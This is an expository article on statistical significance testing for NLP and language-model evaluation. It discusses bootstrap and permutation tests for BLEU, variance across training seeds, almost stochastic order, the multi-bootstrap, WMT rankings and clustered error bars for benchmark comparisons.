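Suppose a system translates two sentences, and each translation is ten words long, like its reference.

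| | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 8/10 | 6/9 | 4/8 | 3/7 | 58.1 |
| Sentence 2 | 6/10 | 3/9 | 1/8 | 0/7 | 0 |
| Both together | 14/20 | 9/18 | 5/16 | 3/14 | 39.1 |

The two sentence scores average 29.1, but the BLEU score for the pair is 39.1. Sentence 2 scores zero on its own because it has no four-word match, yet its shorter matches still count towards the pair's score. Koehn (2004) points out in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation* that a t-test has no basis for BLEU, because it tests an average of item scores and BLEU is not such an average.

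### Precision and F-score

The F-score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so it is not an average over items either. *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* (Yeh, 2000) shows that a common test can give badly wrong results for such measures. In one example, two methods searched the same text for modifiers, such as expressions of time. The first found 95, of which 47 were correct (49% precision), and the second found 39, of which 25 were correct (64%). A chi-square test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.12, but it assumes that the two methods' results are independent.

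Yeh instead used a permutation test, which took the 86 answers that only one of the methods had given, assigned each at random to one method or the other, and recalculated the precisions. After about a million shuffles, the two-sided p-value was below 0.04. The same procedure gives a one-sided p-value of 0.014 for the F-scores, which were 47.5% and 35.2%.

The tests disagree because the standard error of a difference depends on the correlation r between the two results:

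SE² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂

If two systems' scores have equal standard errors and a correlation r of 0.5, assuming independence makes the standard error of their difference 41% too large. If r is 0.8, the estimate is 2.24 times the correct value. Yeh measured r for recall and found a median of 0.38 between two quite different methods. Between variants of one method, r was at least 0.5 in 37 of 40 comparisons. Tests that assume independence are therefore least accurate when a researcher compares a system with a slightly modified version of itself, which is a very common experiment.

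### Koehn's paired bootstrap

Koehn's solution for BLEU was to resample sentences and recalculate the whole score each time.

1. Translate a test set of n sentences with both systems.
2. Draw n sentences at random with replacement, keeping the two translations of each sentence together.
3. Calculate both systems' BLEU scores on this new set and note which is higher.
4. Repeat 1,000 times.
5. If one system wins at least 95% of the time, conclude that it is better.

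This is fast because the computer can store each sentence's match counts and lengths once and simply add them up for each new set.

To check the bootstrap, Koehn trained the same translation software on several source languages so that, for example, a Spanish-to-English system and a Danish-to-English system could translate the same sentences. Koehn treated scores on 30,000 sentences as the true values, then divided those sentences into smaller test sets and recorded how often the bootstrap correctly identified the better system.

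| Systems compared | True gap in BLEU | 100 sentences | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese and Danish | 0.5 | 7% | 12% | 10% | 30% |
| Danish and Greek | 1.6 | 24% | 48% | 74% | 100% |
| Spanish and Danish | 2.0 | 31% | 65% | 96% | 100% |
| German and Finnish | 2.4 | 53% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Danish and German | 4.3 | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These percentages estimate power. A test set of 300 sentences was usually enough to detect a gap of 2 points or more, but even 3,000 sentences were seldom enough to detect a gap of half a point.

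Scores also varied more when the test sentences were consecutive. The Spanish system's scores ranged from 21 to 37 on blocks of 300 consecutive sentences, but only from 27 to 31 on sets of 300 drawn from different parts of the corpus. Neighbouring sentences tend to share a topic and style, so they are not independent.

Koehn also checked how often the conclusions were right. Of the 394 conclusions that the bootstrap rated between 95% and 97.9% significant, 98% were right, and Koehn concluded that the method is conservative. This evidence is weaker than it looks because every pair of systems really did differ, eight of the nine by at least 1.5 points, so the experiment did not measure the false positive rate. For the one close pair, Portuguese and Danish, the test on 100 sentences reached the right conclusion 7% of the time and the wrong one 2% of the time, so about two in nine of its significant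 results were wrong.

### Counting beyond twice the gap

A p-value requires a distribution of differences centred on zero, but bootstrap differences cluster around the observed difference. Suppose a new system leads by 1.0 BLEU point and the bootstrap differences have a standard deviation of 0.6. Counting the resamples with a difference of at least 1.0 gives a p-value of about 0.5, and would give about the same for almost any gap and any test set.

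The remedy is to subtract the observed gap from every bootstrap difference. A shifted difference of at least 1.0 corresponds to an original difference of at least 2.0, so the p-value is the share of resamples whose original difference is at least twice the gap, about 0.048 here. Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012) calculate the p-value this way in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*.

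If the bootstrap differences are symmetric around the gap, as they roughly are for large test sets, as many fall below zero as above 2.0. The p-value is then the share of resamples in which the new system loses, so Koehn's count of wins avoids the centring error. But the test is one-sided, so a researcher who applies the 95% rule to whichever system is ahead has a false positive rate of about 10%. Requiring wins in 97.5% of resamples lowers the rate to 5%.

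### Does the bootstrap reject too easily?

The main alternative for BLEU is approximate randomization, the paired permutation test with random swaps. It recalculates both systems' scores on the full test set after each round of swaps.

Riezler and Maxwell (2005), in *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT*, compared this test with a centred bootstrap. They built five variants of a translation system, all meant to be equivalent to the original, and scored them with NIST, a relative of BLEU that gives more weight to rarer word sequences. The last column of the table below is not in their paper.

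| Systems | NIST difference | Randomization p-value | Bootstrap p-value | Bootstrap p-value, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.029 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.028 | 0.079 | 0.039 | 0.078 |
| 1 and 6 | 0.036 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.026 |

At a significance level of 0.015, chosen to allow for five comparisons, three differences were significant under the bootstrap and none under randomization. Riezler and Maxwell concluded that the bootstrap produces more false positives and recommended randomization.

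The last column suggests a simpler explanation. The bootstrap p-values are almost exactly half the randomization ones, which is what one would expect if one test were one-sided and the other two-sided. Their randomization test counts large differences in either direction. Their bootstrap takes the absolute difference in each resample and subtracts the average, so in practice it counts only resamples beyond about twice the gap in the direction of the observed lead. (Doubling works less well for a separate comparison of BLEU scores, where the p-values were 0.158 and 0.10.)

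The experiment is also a poor measure of false positives, because all five comparisons share system 1 and the same sentences. Even randomization gave p-values of 0.05 or less in four of the five, so the systems may not have been equivalent. *Statistical significance testing* (2020), an online guide for translation researchers, cites a 2014 study in which the bootstrap and randomization appeared to lead to the same conclusions. For a typical translation test set, the choice between them matters less than whether both tests are one-sided or both two-sided.

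### Why no number of BLEU points is enough

Many researchers prefer a rule of thumb, such as treating any gain of half a BLEU point as real. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues examined such rules by running the bootstrap on every pair of systems from several public competitions. For summarization, 47 pairs had p-values between 0.04 and 0.06, and 95% of these borderline pairs had gains below 1.10 points of ROUGE, the usual score for summaries. A reading group at ÚFAL (2013), a linguistics institute in Prague, listed the paper's thresholds for other tasks.

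| Task | Measure | Test set | Related systems | Unrelated systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | BLEU | 2,034 sentences | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Dependency parsing | Accuracy | 690 sentences | 1.20 | 1.51 |
| Constituency parsing | F-score | One section of the *Wall Street Journal* data | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Word alignment | Error rate | 100 sentences | 0.50 | 1.12 |

The rules of thumb were fairly accurate for a given test set, but they don't transfer well, because the threshold falls as the test set grows and is lower for related systems. O'Connor (2018) asks, in lecture slides that reproduce parts of the paper (*Statistical Testing in NLP (II)*), whether the threshold is lower for systems from one research group because of something the researchers did or just because paired testing is working correctly. Yeh's formula favours the second explanation, since related systems have more highly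 correlated scores, which makes the standard error of their difference smaller.

The threshold can be much higher for other pairs of systems. In Koehn's experiments, a true gap of 1.6 points reached significance on about half of the 300-sentence test sets, so the threshold there was about 1.6. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the threshold on 2,034 sentences would be about 0.6, well above the 0.37 in the table. Koehn's systems translated from different languages, which probably made their errors less alike.

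Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) give an extreme case in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*. They replaced one sentence of a system's Japanese-to-English output with the same token repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7, a drop that would look very large in a paper, but the paired bootstrap found no significant difference. About 37% of resamples leave out the altered sentence, which makes the two outputs identical, so the original can score higher in only about 63% of them. A randomization test would give a p-value of 1, because one version or the other always has the bad sentence.

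This example shows that you can't tell from the size of a difference alone how many sentences produced it. Marie and colleagues say it shows that significance is independent of the size of a difference, but that goes too far, because a large gain spread over many sentences is much more likely to be significant than a small one.

Even a significant gain may not carry over to other kinds of text. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared pairs of parsers on one section of the *Wall Street Journal* data. Among pairs with p-values between 0.04 and 0.08, the parser that did better on that section also did better on another section in 83% of cases. On the Brown corpus, a more varied collection of American English, it did better in only 48% of cases, no better than chance. Among pairs with p-values between 0.00125 and 0.0025, it did better on the Brown corpus in 73% of cases.

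### The decline of testing

Marie and colleagues read 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them, and 74.3% used neither another measure of overall quality nor human evaluation. The share of papers with a significance test peaked at 65.0% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016.

One reason may be that researchers increasingly copied scores from earlier papers without having the translations that a paired test needs. Nearly 40% of the 2019 and 2020 papers copied scores. Copied scores are also hard to compare. Marie and colleagues raised one system's BLEU score from 36.6 to 39.5 by changing only how they split the text into tokens and standardised its punctuation. Software is no longer much of an obstacle to testing, since SacreBLEU, the standard scoring tool, has offered both the bootstrap and approximate randomization since version 2.0.

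A significant difference in BLEU does not necessarily mean that one system translates better. In a 2020 competition for Japanese-to-English translation, NiuTrans scored 26.6 BLEU and Tohoku University's system scored 25.5, a significant difference. On chrF, which compares sequences of characters, Tohoku's system led by 0.001, which was not significant. Human judges also ranked Tohoku's system first. More test sentences would have made the BLEU difference more significant without making it a better guide to quality.

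### Human ratings at WMT

That competition was part of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, whose main contest now ranks its leading systems by human ratings. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators marked the errors in each translation and gave it a score for most language pairs. Automatic scores still determined which systems people rated, typically 18 for each language pair. The automatic ranking was final for the other systems, according to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025).

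Many neural metrics score each passage separately and average the results, so a paired t-test can be used to compare systems. But a significance test can't correct a bias in the metric, because resampling the passages reproduces the same bias. In 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, yet human raters placed it well below the best systems.

WMT groups systems into clusters rather than relying only on a strict ranking. Usually, a line separates two clusters only if every system above it is significantly better than every system below it. Two systems in the same cluster can still differ significantly. For example, if A is significantly better than C but neither differs significantly from B, all three share a cluster. In 2025, the human reference translations were in the top cluster for six of 15 language pairs.

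*Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) uses the Wilcoxon rank-sum test to compare human scores for each pair of systems in WMT's official 2022 ratings. The test treats the two sets of ratings as independent, so it loses the advantage of pairing when both systems have translated the same passages. WMT's 2026 contest again uses human evaluation, and its findings are subtitled "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale", according to the reference list of *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on a family of translation models. If "contrastive" means that raters see competing translations side by side, a paired test would be the natural choice.

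The number of clusters depends heavily on the quality of the ratings. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, a 2026 paper, re-rated the output of eight WMT systems. WMT's own scores separated them into only two clusters, one containing seven systems. New ratings under the same protocol gave six clusters, and the paper's own protocol gave seven. More clusters are useful only if the order is right, but the rankings were inconsistent across protocols and metrics.

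Neighbouring sentences are still a problem. The English literary passages in the 2025 test set came from the first two chapters of a single amateur story, divided into 85 segments. A significance test that treated those segments as independent could find a significant difference that holds only for that story.

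## Score distributions over training runs

A researcher who proposes a new training method usually wants to show that the method is better, not just that one system trained with it is better. The random seed determines a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. Changing only the seed changed the scores of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek model by several points. Paired tests on test items do not account for this variation.

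Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, showed that this variation can reverse a published ranking. Their example was named entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places and organisations in text. Xuezhe Ma and Eduard Hovy had reported a significant improvement over a system by Guillaume Lample and colleagues. Reimers and Gurevych retrained both systems with the original code, changing only the random seed.

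| System | Published F-score | Runs | Lowest | Median | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 | 0.24 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 | 0.18 |

Lample's system was better overall, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the two sets of scores gave p < 0.01. If the scores are roughly normal, Ma and Hovy's system would still win a little more than a quarter of comparisons between single runs. None of the 86 runs of Ma and Hovy's system reached the system's published score.

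Reimers and Gurevych also used a permutation test to compare the best and worst runs of Ma and Hovy's system. The p-value was below 0.0001, even after a correction for the number of seeds. The test correctly detected a difference between the two trained networks, but both came from the same method.

Choosing the run that scored best on separate development data did not solve the problem. For Lample's system, the run with the highest development score got 90.31 on the test set, while the run with the second-highest got 91.00.

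To see how common such gaps are, they trained 1,830 network configurations twice each, with different seeds, on five tasks.

| Task | Median gap between two runs | 95th percentile | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.17 | 0.78 | 1.55 |
| Chunking (finding short phrases) | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Named entity recognition | 0.38 | 1.08 | 2.59 |
| Entity recognition, including phrases such as "U.S. president" | 0.72 | 2.10 | 8.23 |
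| Event detection | 0.43 | 1.23 | 1.73 |

For named entity recognition, the median gap between two runs of one configuration was larger than the 0.27 points between the two published scores.

Clark, Dyer and colleagues (2011), in *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation*, had found the same problem in an older kind of translation system, in which a partly random optimizer sets the components' weights. They ran the optimizer 300 times for each of two Chinese-to-English systems and 50 times for each of two German-to-English ones. The better Chinese-to-English system led by 1.5 BLEU points on average, and the better German-to-English one by 0.2. The p-values come from the paired permutation test.

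| Runs compared | Chinese p-value | German p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky run of the weaker system, unlucky run of the better one | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Median run of each | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Unlucky run of the weaker system, lucky run of the better one | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
| Five random runs of each (middle 95% of simulations) | 0.001–0.034 | 0.001–0.38 |

Clark and colleagues recommend at least three runs, and more for subtle effects. The German results suggest that three is often too few. Averaging over runs makes a lucky result less likely, but the test still swaps single sentences, so it does not measure how much the average would change with new runs. To draw conclusions about a method, researchers have to treat the run as the unit of observation, just as they have to treat the document as the unit when comparing word frequencies.

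### Stochastic dominance

With several runs of each method, a researcher can compare the means with a t-test. Dror, Shlomov and Reichart (2019), in *Deep Dominance*, object that this is not always enough, because a method with a higher mean may also be much more erratic. They compare quantiles instead. The quantile function F⁻¹(t) gives the score that a share t of the runs do not exceed, so F⁻¹(0.5) is the median. If method A has the quantile function F⁻¹ and method B has G⁻¹, A stochastically dominates B when:

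F⁻¹(t) ≥ G⁻¹(t) for every t between 0 and 1

A exactly dominates B if A's score is at least as good as B's at every quantile, from the worst runs through the median to the best. This is rare because a single quantile where B is better rules it out. For example, the cumulative distributions of two normals with different spreads always cross, so neither dominates the other even if their means are far apart.

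Almost stochastic order (ASO) allows some exceptions. It uses the violation ratio, which is the share of the total squared gap that comes from places where A is behind:

ε(F, G) = ∫ over violations (F⁻¹(t) − G⁻¹(t))² dt / ∫ from 0 to 1 (F⁻¹(t) − G⁻¹(t))² dt

The ratio is 0 if A dominates B completely and 1 if B dominates A. If A and B have the same number of runs, the researcher can sort both sets of scores and compare them rank by rank.

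| Rank | Method A | Method B | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 80 | 79 | +1 | 1 |
| Middle | 84 | 85 | −1 | 1 |
| Highest | 90 | 88 | +2 | 4 |

A is behind only in the middle, so ε = 1/(1 + 1 + 4) = 1/6, or about 0.17.

The observed ratio depends on which runs the researcher happened to get, so the test uses an upper bound, based on a bootstrap of each method's runs. At 95% confidence the bound is:

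ε_min = ε + 1.645 × (bootstrap standard deviation of ε)

Dror and colleagues declare A better if ε_min is below 0.5.

In the example, there are 27 × 27 = 729 equally likely resamples, and the standard deviation of ε across them is 0.42. The bound is therefore 0.17 + 0.70, or about 0.86, so A does not count as better under the test. A single run can change the ratio substantially. If A's middle run had scored 86, ε would be 0, and if its highest run had scored 87, ε would be 2/3. A permutation test on whole runs can't establish whether A is better either, because three runs of each method are too few, just as three sentences from each text were.

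### When the test and the mean disagree

Dror and colleagues applied ASO to 510 comparisons from Reimers and Gurevych's experiments, in which both the seeds and the network settings varied. They also used a simpler rule, under which a method is better only if it has both a higher mean and a smaller standard deviation. The simpler rule was inconclusive in 260 of the 510 comparisons because the method with the higher mean did not have the smaller standard deviation.

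One of these comparisons was about dropout, which means randomly switching off parts of a network during training.

| | Variational dropout | No dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,599 | 225 |
| Mean F-score | 88.50 | 87.72 |
| Median | 88.96 | 87.99 |
| Highest | 90.98 | 89.95 |
| Lowest | 1.19 | 55.47 |
| Standard deviation | 3.92 | 2.47 |

Variational dropout had the higher mean, median and maximum, but ASO favoured no dropout, with a bound of 0.028. Dror and colleagues defend this result, arguing that variational dropout is less predictable.

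The result is largely due to squaring the gaps. The worst run with variational dropout is 54 points below the worst run without it. Squared and divided by 2,599 runs, that one gap adds about 1.1 to the total, slightly more than a one-point lead in all the other runs would. A few failed runs can therefore outweigh a consistent advantage. This weighting makes sense if a failed run would have serious consequences, but a researcher who sees a score of 1% on the development data will normally train the network again, and for that researcher variational dropout is the better choice.

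Another comparison was between two optimizers for part-of-speech tagging. Adam had the higher mean accuracy, 92.24% against 91.90% for RMSprop, but RMSprop had the higher median, 93.49% against 93.19%. The ASO result was in favour of Adam, consistent with the mean, with a bound of 0.016.

### The cut-off

ASO picked a winner in all 510 comparisons. Dror and colleagues take this as evidence of its power, but a test that always picks a winner should arouse suspicion. They state that the bounds for the two directions add up to 1, so one method nearly always falls below 0.5. The sum can't be exactly 1 for a finite number of runs, because the formula adds a positive margin in both directions. In the three-run example, neither method's bound is below 0.5.

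Their check on false positives supports the same conclusion. They compared 255 sets of scores with copies of themselves, after adding random noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. The results averaged 0.502, and 95% of them were between 0.396 and 0.631. If values below 0.5 count as wins for one side and values above 0.5 as wins for the other, nearly all of these comparisons also have a winner. For this check, they instead used a stricter cut-off of 0.4.

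Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022) recommend a cut-off of 0.2 in *deep-significance*, their paper on a software package that includes ASO. They measured error rates on simulated scores from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1.5. They gave both methods the same mean to measure false positives, and set the means 0.5 apart to measure missed differences.

| Test | False positives, 5 runs | False positives, 20 runs | Missed differences, 5 runs | Missed differences, 20 runs |
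|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASO, cut-off 0.5 | 21.6% | 17.0% | 65.0% | 44.4% |
| ASO, cut-off 0.2 | 6.0% | 2.8% | 87.0% | 84.8% |
| t-test, p < 0.05 | 4.8% | 4.6% | 88.3% | 73.2% |
| Permutation test, p < 0.05 | 2.9% | 4.7% | 91.8% | 73.6% |
| Bootstrap, p < 0.05 | 8.5% | 5.8% | 79.6% | 70.9% |

The 0.5 cut-off gives about four times as many false positives as expected at a 95% confidence level. This is likely because the theory behind the bound does not cover identical distributions, for which the violation ratio is 0/0. The 0.2 cut-off corrects the false positive rate, but at 20 runs it misses more differences than the t-test. Ulmer and colleagues accept this because they consider false positives more harmful. The deep-significance documentation also recommends reporting ε_min itself.

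ASO can still give confusing results on small samples. In a demonstration with a program that learns to balance a pole, Ulmer and colleagues compared two training settings and got a bound of 0.02, a clear win for one of them. In a table comparing three settings, the same pair has a bound of 1.0 in both directions, which means neither wins. The table includes a correction for multiple comparisons, but that could have raised 0.02 only to about 0.03.

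For most comparisons of training methods, a t-test or permutation test on the runs' scores is easier to interpret than ASO. ASO is more useful when the worst runs matter as much as the average.

### Resampling runs and test items together

Tests on run scores account for variation between training runs but usually treat the test set as fixed, while paired tests on items do the reverse. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, an early Google language model, 25 times with different seeds and developed the multi-bootstrap, which accounts for variation in both training runs and test items.

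1. Draw 25 training runs at random with replacement.
2. Draw a test set of the original size at random with replacement.
3. Calculate each method's average score for the drawn runs on the drawn items, and take the difference.
4. Repeat 1,000 times. The one-sided p-value is the share of resamples in which the supposedly better method does worse.

Both methods always use the same drawn items. If the new method starts from the old method's trained models, both also use the same drawn runs, because an unusually good or bad starting model affects both scores. Otherwise, each method uses separately drawn runs.

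Sellam and colleagues tested two ways of reducing gender bias. They measured bias as the correlation between a system's tendency to link pronouns with 60 occupations and the real proportions of men and women in those jobs. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the 25 original models, so a study of a single model could have found either a weak or a strong correlation. Training the same models a little longer on text with swapped gendered pronouns lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001).

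They then trained 25 new models from scratch on the swapped text. The average fell further, from 0.26 to 0.19, but the p-value depended on what they resampled.

| What varies | p-value | What the result applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs only | 0.005 | New models, same 60 occupations |
| Occupations only | 0.053 | Same models, new occupations |
| Both | 0.132 | New models and new occupations |

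A researcher who resampled only the runs would have reported a clear improvement, but the evidence does not show that the improvement extends to other occupations.

The multi-bootstrap also needs a reasonable number of runs. With only three, one resample in nine consists of the same run three times, and the estimated standard error of the average is typically about 18% too small, compared with 2% for 25 runs.

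### Models that developers train only once

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and lists repeated training among the proposed safeguards for significance claims. Repeated training was practical for BERT, which took about four and a half days per run on 16 of Google's AI chips, but it rarely is for a frontier model, which its developer may train only once.

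A researcher with only one training run can still resample the test questions and the model's answers to them. They may also be able to repeat a final stage of training that takes little compute, or train small models several times with the same method. But repeating the final stage does not measure variation from the main training run, and small models may vary more or less than large ones. Sellam and colleagues advise treating a model with only one run as fixed and making no claim about how much its scores would vary across runs. Comparing fixed models is enough for a customer choosing between two finished models, but it gives weak evidence to a developer who wants to credit a higher score to a new architecture or data set.

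Later work has used stochastic dominance to compare finished models. In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) compare the score distributions of individual outputs, so the sample consists of prompts and answers instead of training runs. They favour second-order dominance, which compares the average of the worst 1% of outputs, the worst 2%, and so on up to 100%. In the three-run example, A does not dominate B in the ordinary sense, but it does in the second-order sense. Starting from the lowest score, A's running totals are 80, 164 and 254, and B's are 79, 164 and 252, so A's total is never lower.

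The test avoids the need to choose a cut-off by averaging each model's violation ratios against all its rivals and checking whether one model's average is lower than another's. The evaluation covered 12 models on 5,000 instructions and combined eight automatic measures into one score per output. Flan-T5 ranked sixth by mean win rate (how often a model beats the others) but close to last by dominance, because its bad outputs were very bad.

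The dominance ranking also agreed more closely with a ranking from ChatGPT's scores than the ranking by mean win rate did. But Nitsure and colleagues used second-order dominance to turn ChatGPT's scores into a ranking too, which makes this agreement weaker evidence for the method. When they ranked five models by toxicity on a mixture of toxic and harmless prompts, ordinary and second-order dominance gave the same order.

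Combining several measures into one score requires deciding how much each one counts. In *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024) instead test dominance on several measures jointly, accounting for how the measures depend on each other. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) presents a related method that combines automatic scores with human ratings, using only the order of the ratings and no weights. Its authors did the human ratings themselves. They tested the method mainly on open-ended text continuation, so it may work differently for tasks such as translation.

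All these methods need scores with more than two possible values. If every answer is either right or wrong, the more accurate model always dominates, and the comparison reduces to the difference in accuracy.

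## Two language models on one benchmark

Developers usually report a new language model's benchmark scores beside those of rival models, with the highest in bold. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of the AI company Anthropic argues that researchers should analyse these comparisons as experiments. Miller assumes that a benchmark's questions are a random sample from a much larger, unseen population, so the score estimates how the model would do across that population.

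If a model scores sᵢ on question i and averages s̄ over n questions, the standard error is:

SE = √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1))]

When every answer is either right (1) or wrong (0), the standard error of a score s̄ on n questions is almost exactly √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. For a model that gets 65.5% of 5,000 questions right, the standard error is 0.67 percentage points and the interval runs from 64.2% to 66.8%.

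The shorter formula works only for right-or-wrong scores. Miller points out that Meta's 2024 Llama 3 report also used it for F-scores, which can be fractions, and that this tends to make the intervals too wide.

### Two wins out of three

Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, and a buyer choosing between them for programming and mathematics. The buyer compares them on MATH (mathematics problems), HumanEval (programming) and MGSM (grade-school mathematics in several languages).

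| Benchmark | Questions | Galleon | Dreadnought | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 65.5% | 63.0% | +2.5 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 83.6% | 86.7% | −3.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 75.3% | 78.0% | −2.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

(One of Miller's tables gives Dreadnought 87.7% on HumanEval, but only 86.7% fits the difference of 3.1 points.)

Dreadnought scores higher on two of the three benchmarks, by slightly larger margins than Galleon's lead on MATH. But only the interval for MATH excludes zero.

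The intervals come from paired differences. If dᵢ is Galleon's score on question i minus Dreadnought's, the standard error of the average difference d̄ is:

SE(paired) = √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))] = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Miller asks researchers to publish r, the correlation between the two models' scores, alongside the standard errors, so that readers can do a paired test without having the models' scores on each question.

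Pairing is not what changes the result, though. These are the p-values that follow from Miller's figures.

| Benchmark | Unpaired | Paired | Paired and clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.009 | 0.0002 | |
| HumanEval | 0.48 | 0.14 | |
| MGSM | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.12 |

The MATH result is significant even without pairing, and the HumanEval result is not significant with or without it. On MGSM, pairing alone would have made Dreadnought's lead more convincing. But MGSM consists of 250 problems, each in ten languages, and the lead stops being significant only because Miller also allows for this clustering.

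Miller goes too far in concluding that a careful analyst would tend to favour Galleon overall, reversing the first impression that Dreadnought is better. The MGSM interval lies mostly on Dreadnought's side, and 164 programming problems are too few to tell the models apart. Wang suggests combining benchmarks by adding their z-scores (each difference divided by its standard error) and dividing the sum by the square root of the number of benchmarks. For these three, the combined z-score is about 0.4, far short of 1.96. The buyer has good evidence that Galleon is better at the kind of problem in MATH, but no good evidence about which model is better overall.

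### Questions that come in groups

The clustered standard error adds a term for the dependence between related questions, such as questions about one passage or translations of one problem:

SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum covers every pair of different questions i and j in the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. Suppose a benchmark has four passages with two questions each, and a model gets both questions right on two passages and both wrong on the other two. The average is 0.5, and the short formula for eight independent questions gives a standard error of √(0.25/8) = 0.18. Each passage adds 2 × 0.25 to the sum, so the extra term is 2/64 and the clustered standard error is 0.25. This equals the standard error for four independent questions, because the second question on each passage added no information.

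Miller also reports real results for Anthropic models.

| Benchmark | Clusters | Naive SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Reading passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | Translated problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Reading passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

A ratio of 3.05 means that DROP is about as informative as a benchmark with a ninth as many independent questions. DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H has about three, which probably explains part of the difference between them.

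These ratios are for one model's score. To compare two models, the researcher applies the same formula to the differences dᵢ. Clustering often has a smaller effect on the differences, because a hard passage lowers both models' scores, but the effect can also be much larger. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared neighbours among the top ten models on a public leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The fourth-ranked model led the fifth by 6.6 points, or about 15 standard errors if the questions are independent. With subjects as clusters, the lead was only about 2.6 standard errors. For the fifth and sixth models, clustering raised the p-value from 0.00006 to about 0.12. Both gaps came largely from particular subjects.

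Whether this correction is appropriate depends on the population the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. A researcher who wants to know how the models would do on new questions in the same 14 subjects can treat those subjects as fixed rather than as a sample. Clustering by subject is appropriate for conclusions about other subjects, but 14 subjects are few for estimating the variation between subjects. The case for clustering is clearer with reading passages, because researchers are rarely interested in the particular passages in DROP.

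### A normal curve for right-or-wrong answers

Miller's intervals rely on the normal distribution even when scores are only 0 or 1, whereas Dror and colleagues counted t-tests on such scores as a mistake. The choice makes little difference when there are many independent questions, because the paired z-test then gives nearly the same result as McNemar's test.

As before, b is the number of questions that only the first model gets right, and c is the number that only the second gets right.

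| Test | Squared test statistic |
|---|---|
| McNemar's test, no correction | (b − c)² / (b + c) |
| Paired z-test | (b − c)² / (b + c − (b − c)²/n) |

The two statistics differ only in the term (b − c)²/n. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions with a 60–40 split, this term is 0.4 and b + c is 100, so the statistics are 4.00 and 4.02. When the term is large compared with b + c, one model is so far ahead that both tests reject. Wang derives that the paired bootstrap nearly agrees too.

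Versions of McNemar's test can also give p-values on opposite sides of 0.05 on real data. Kotawala compares two open-weight models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, on 10,042 questions from HellaSwag, where the model has to pick the most plausible continuation of a description. Their scores differed by 0.46 points. The p-value was 0.049 with the chi-square version and 0.054 with the exact version, although the evidence is practically the same in both cases.

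### Noise from questions and noise from answers

Miller splits the variance of a score into one part from the choice of questions and another from the randomness of the answers:

Var(s̄) = (Var(x) + average σ²) / n

Here x is the model's expected score on a question, which varies with the question's difficulty, and σ² is the variance of its score over repeated attempts at the same question. Wang calls the first part data noise and the second prediction noise.

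Averaging K answers to each question divides the average σ² by K and leaves Var(x) unchanged. Suppose a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so that Var(x) is 1/12 and the average σ² is 1/6. Two answers per question then reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. The researcher has to average the answers to each question first and then calculate the standard error across questions, because treating all the answers as independent would make the standard error too small.

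When a model answers multiple-choice questions without writing out its reasoning, the researcher can score each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct option. This removes the answer noise completely.

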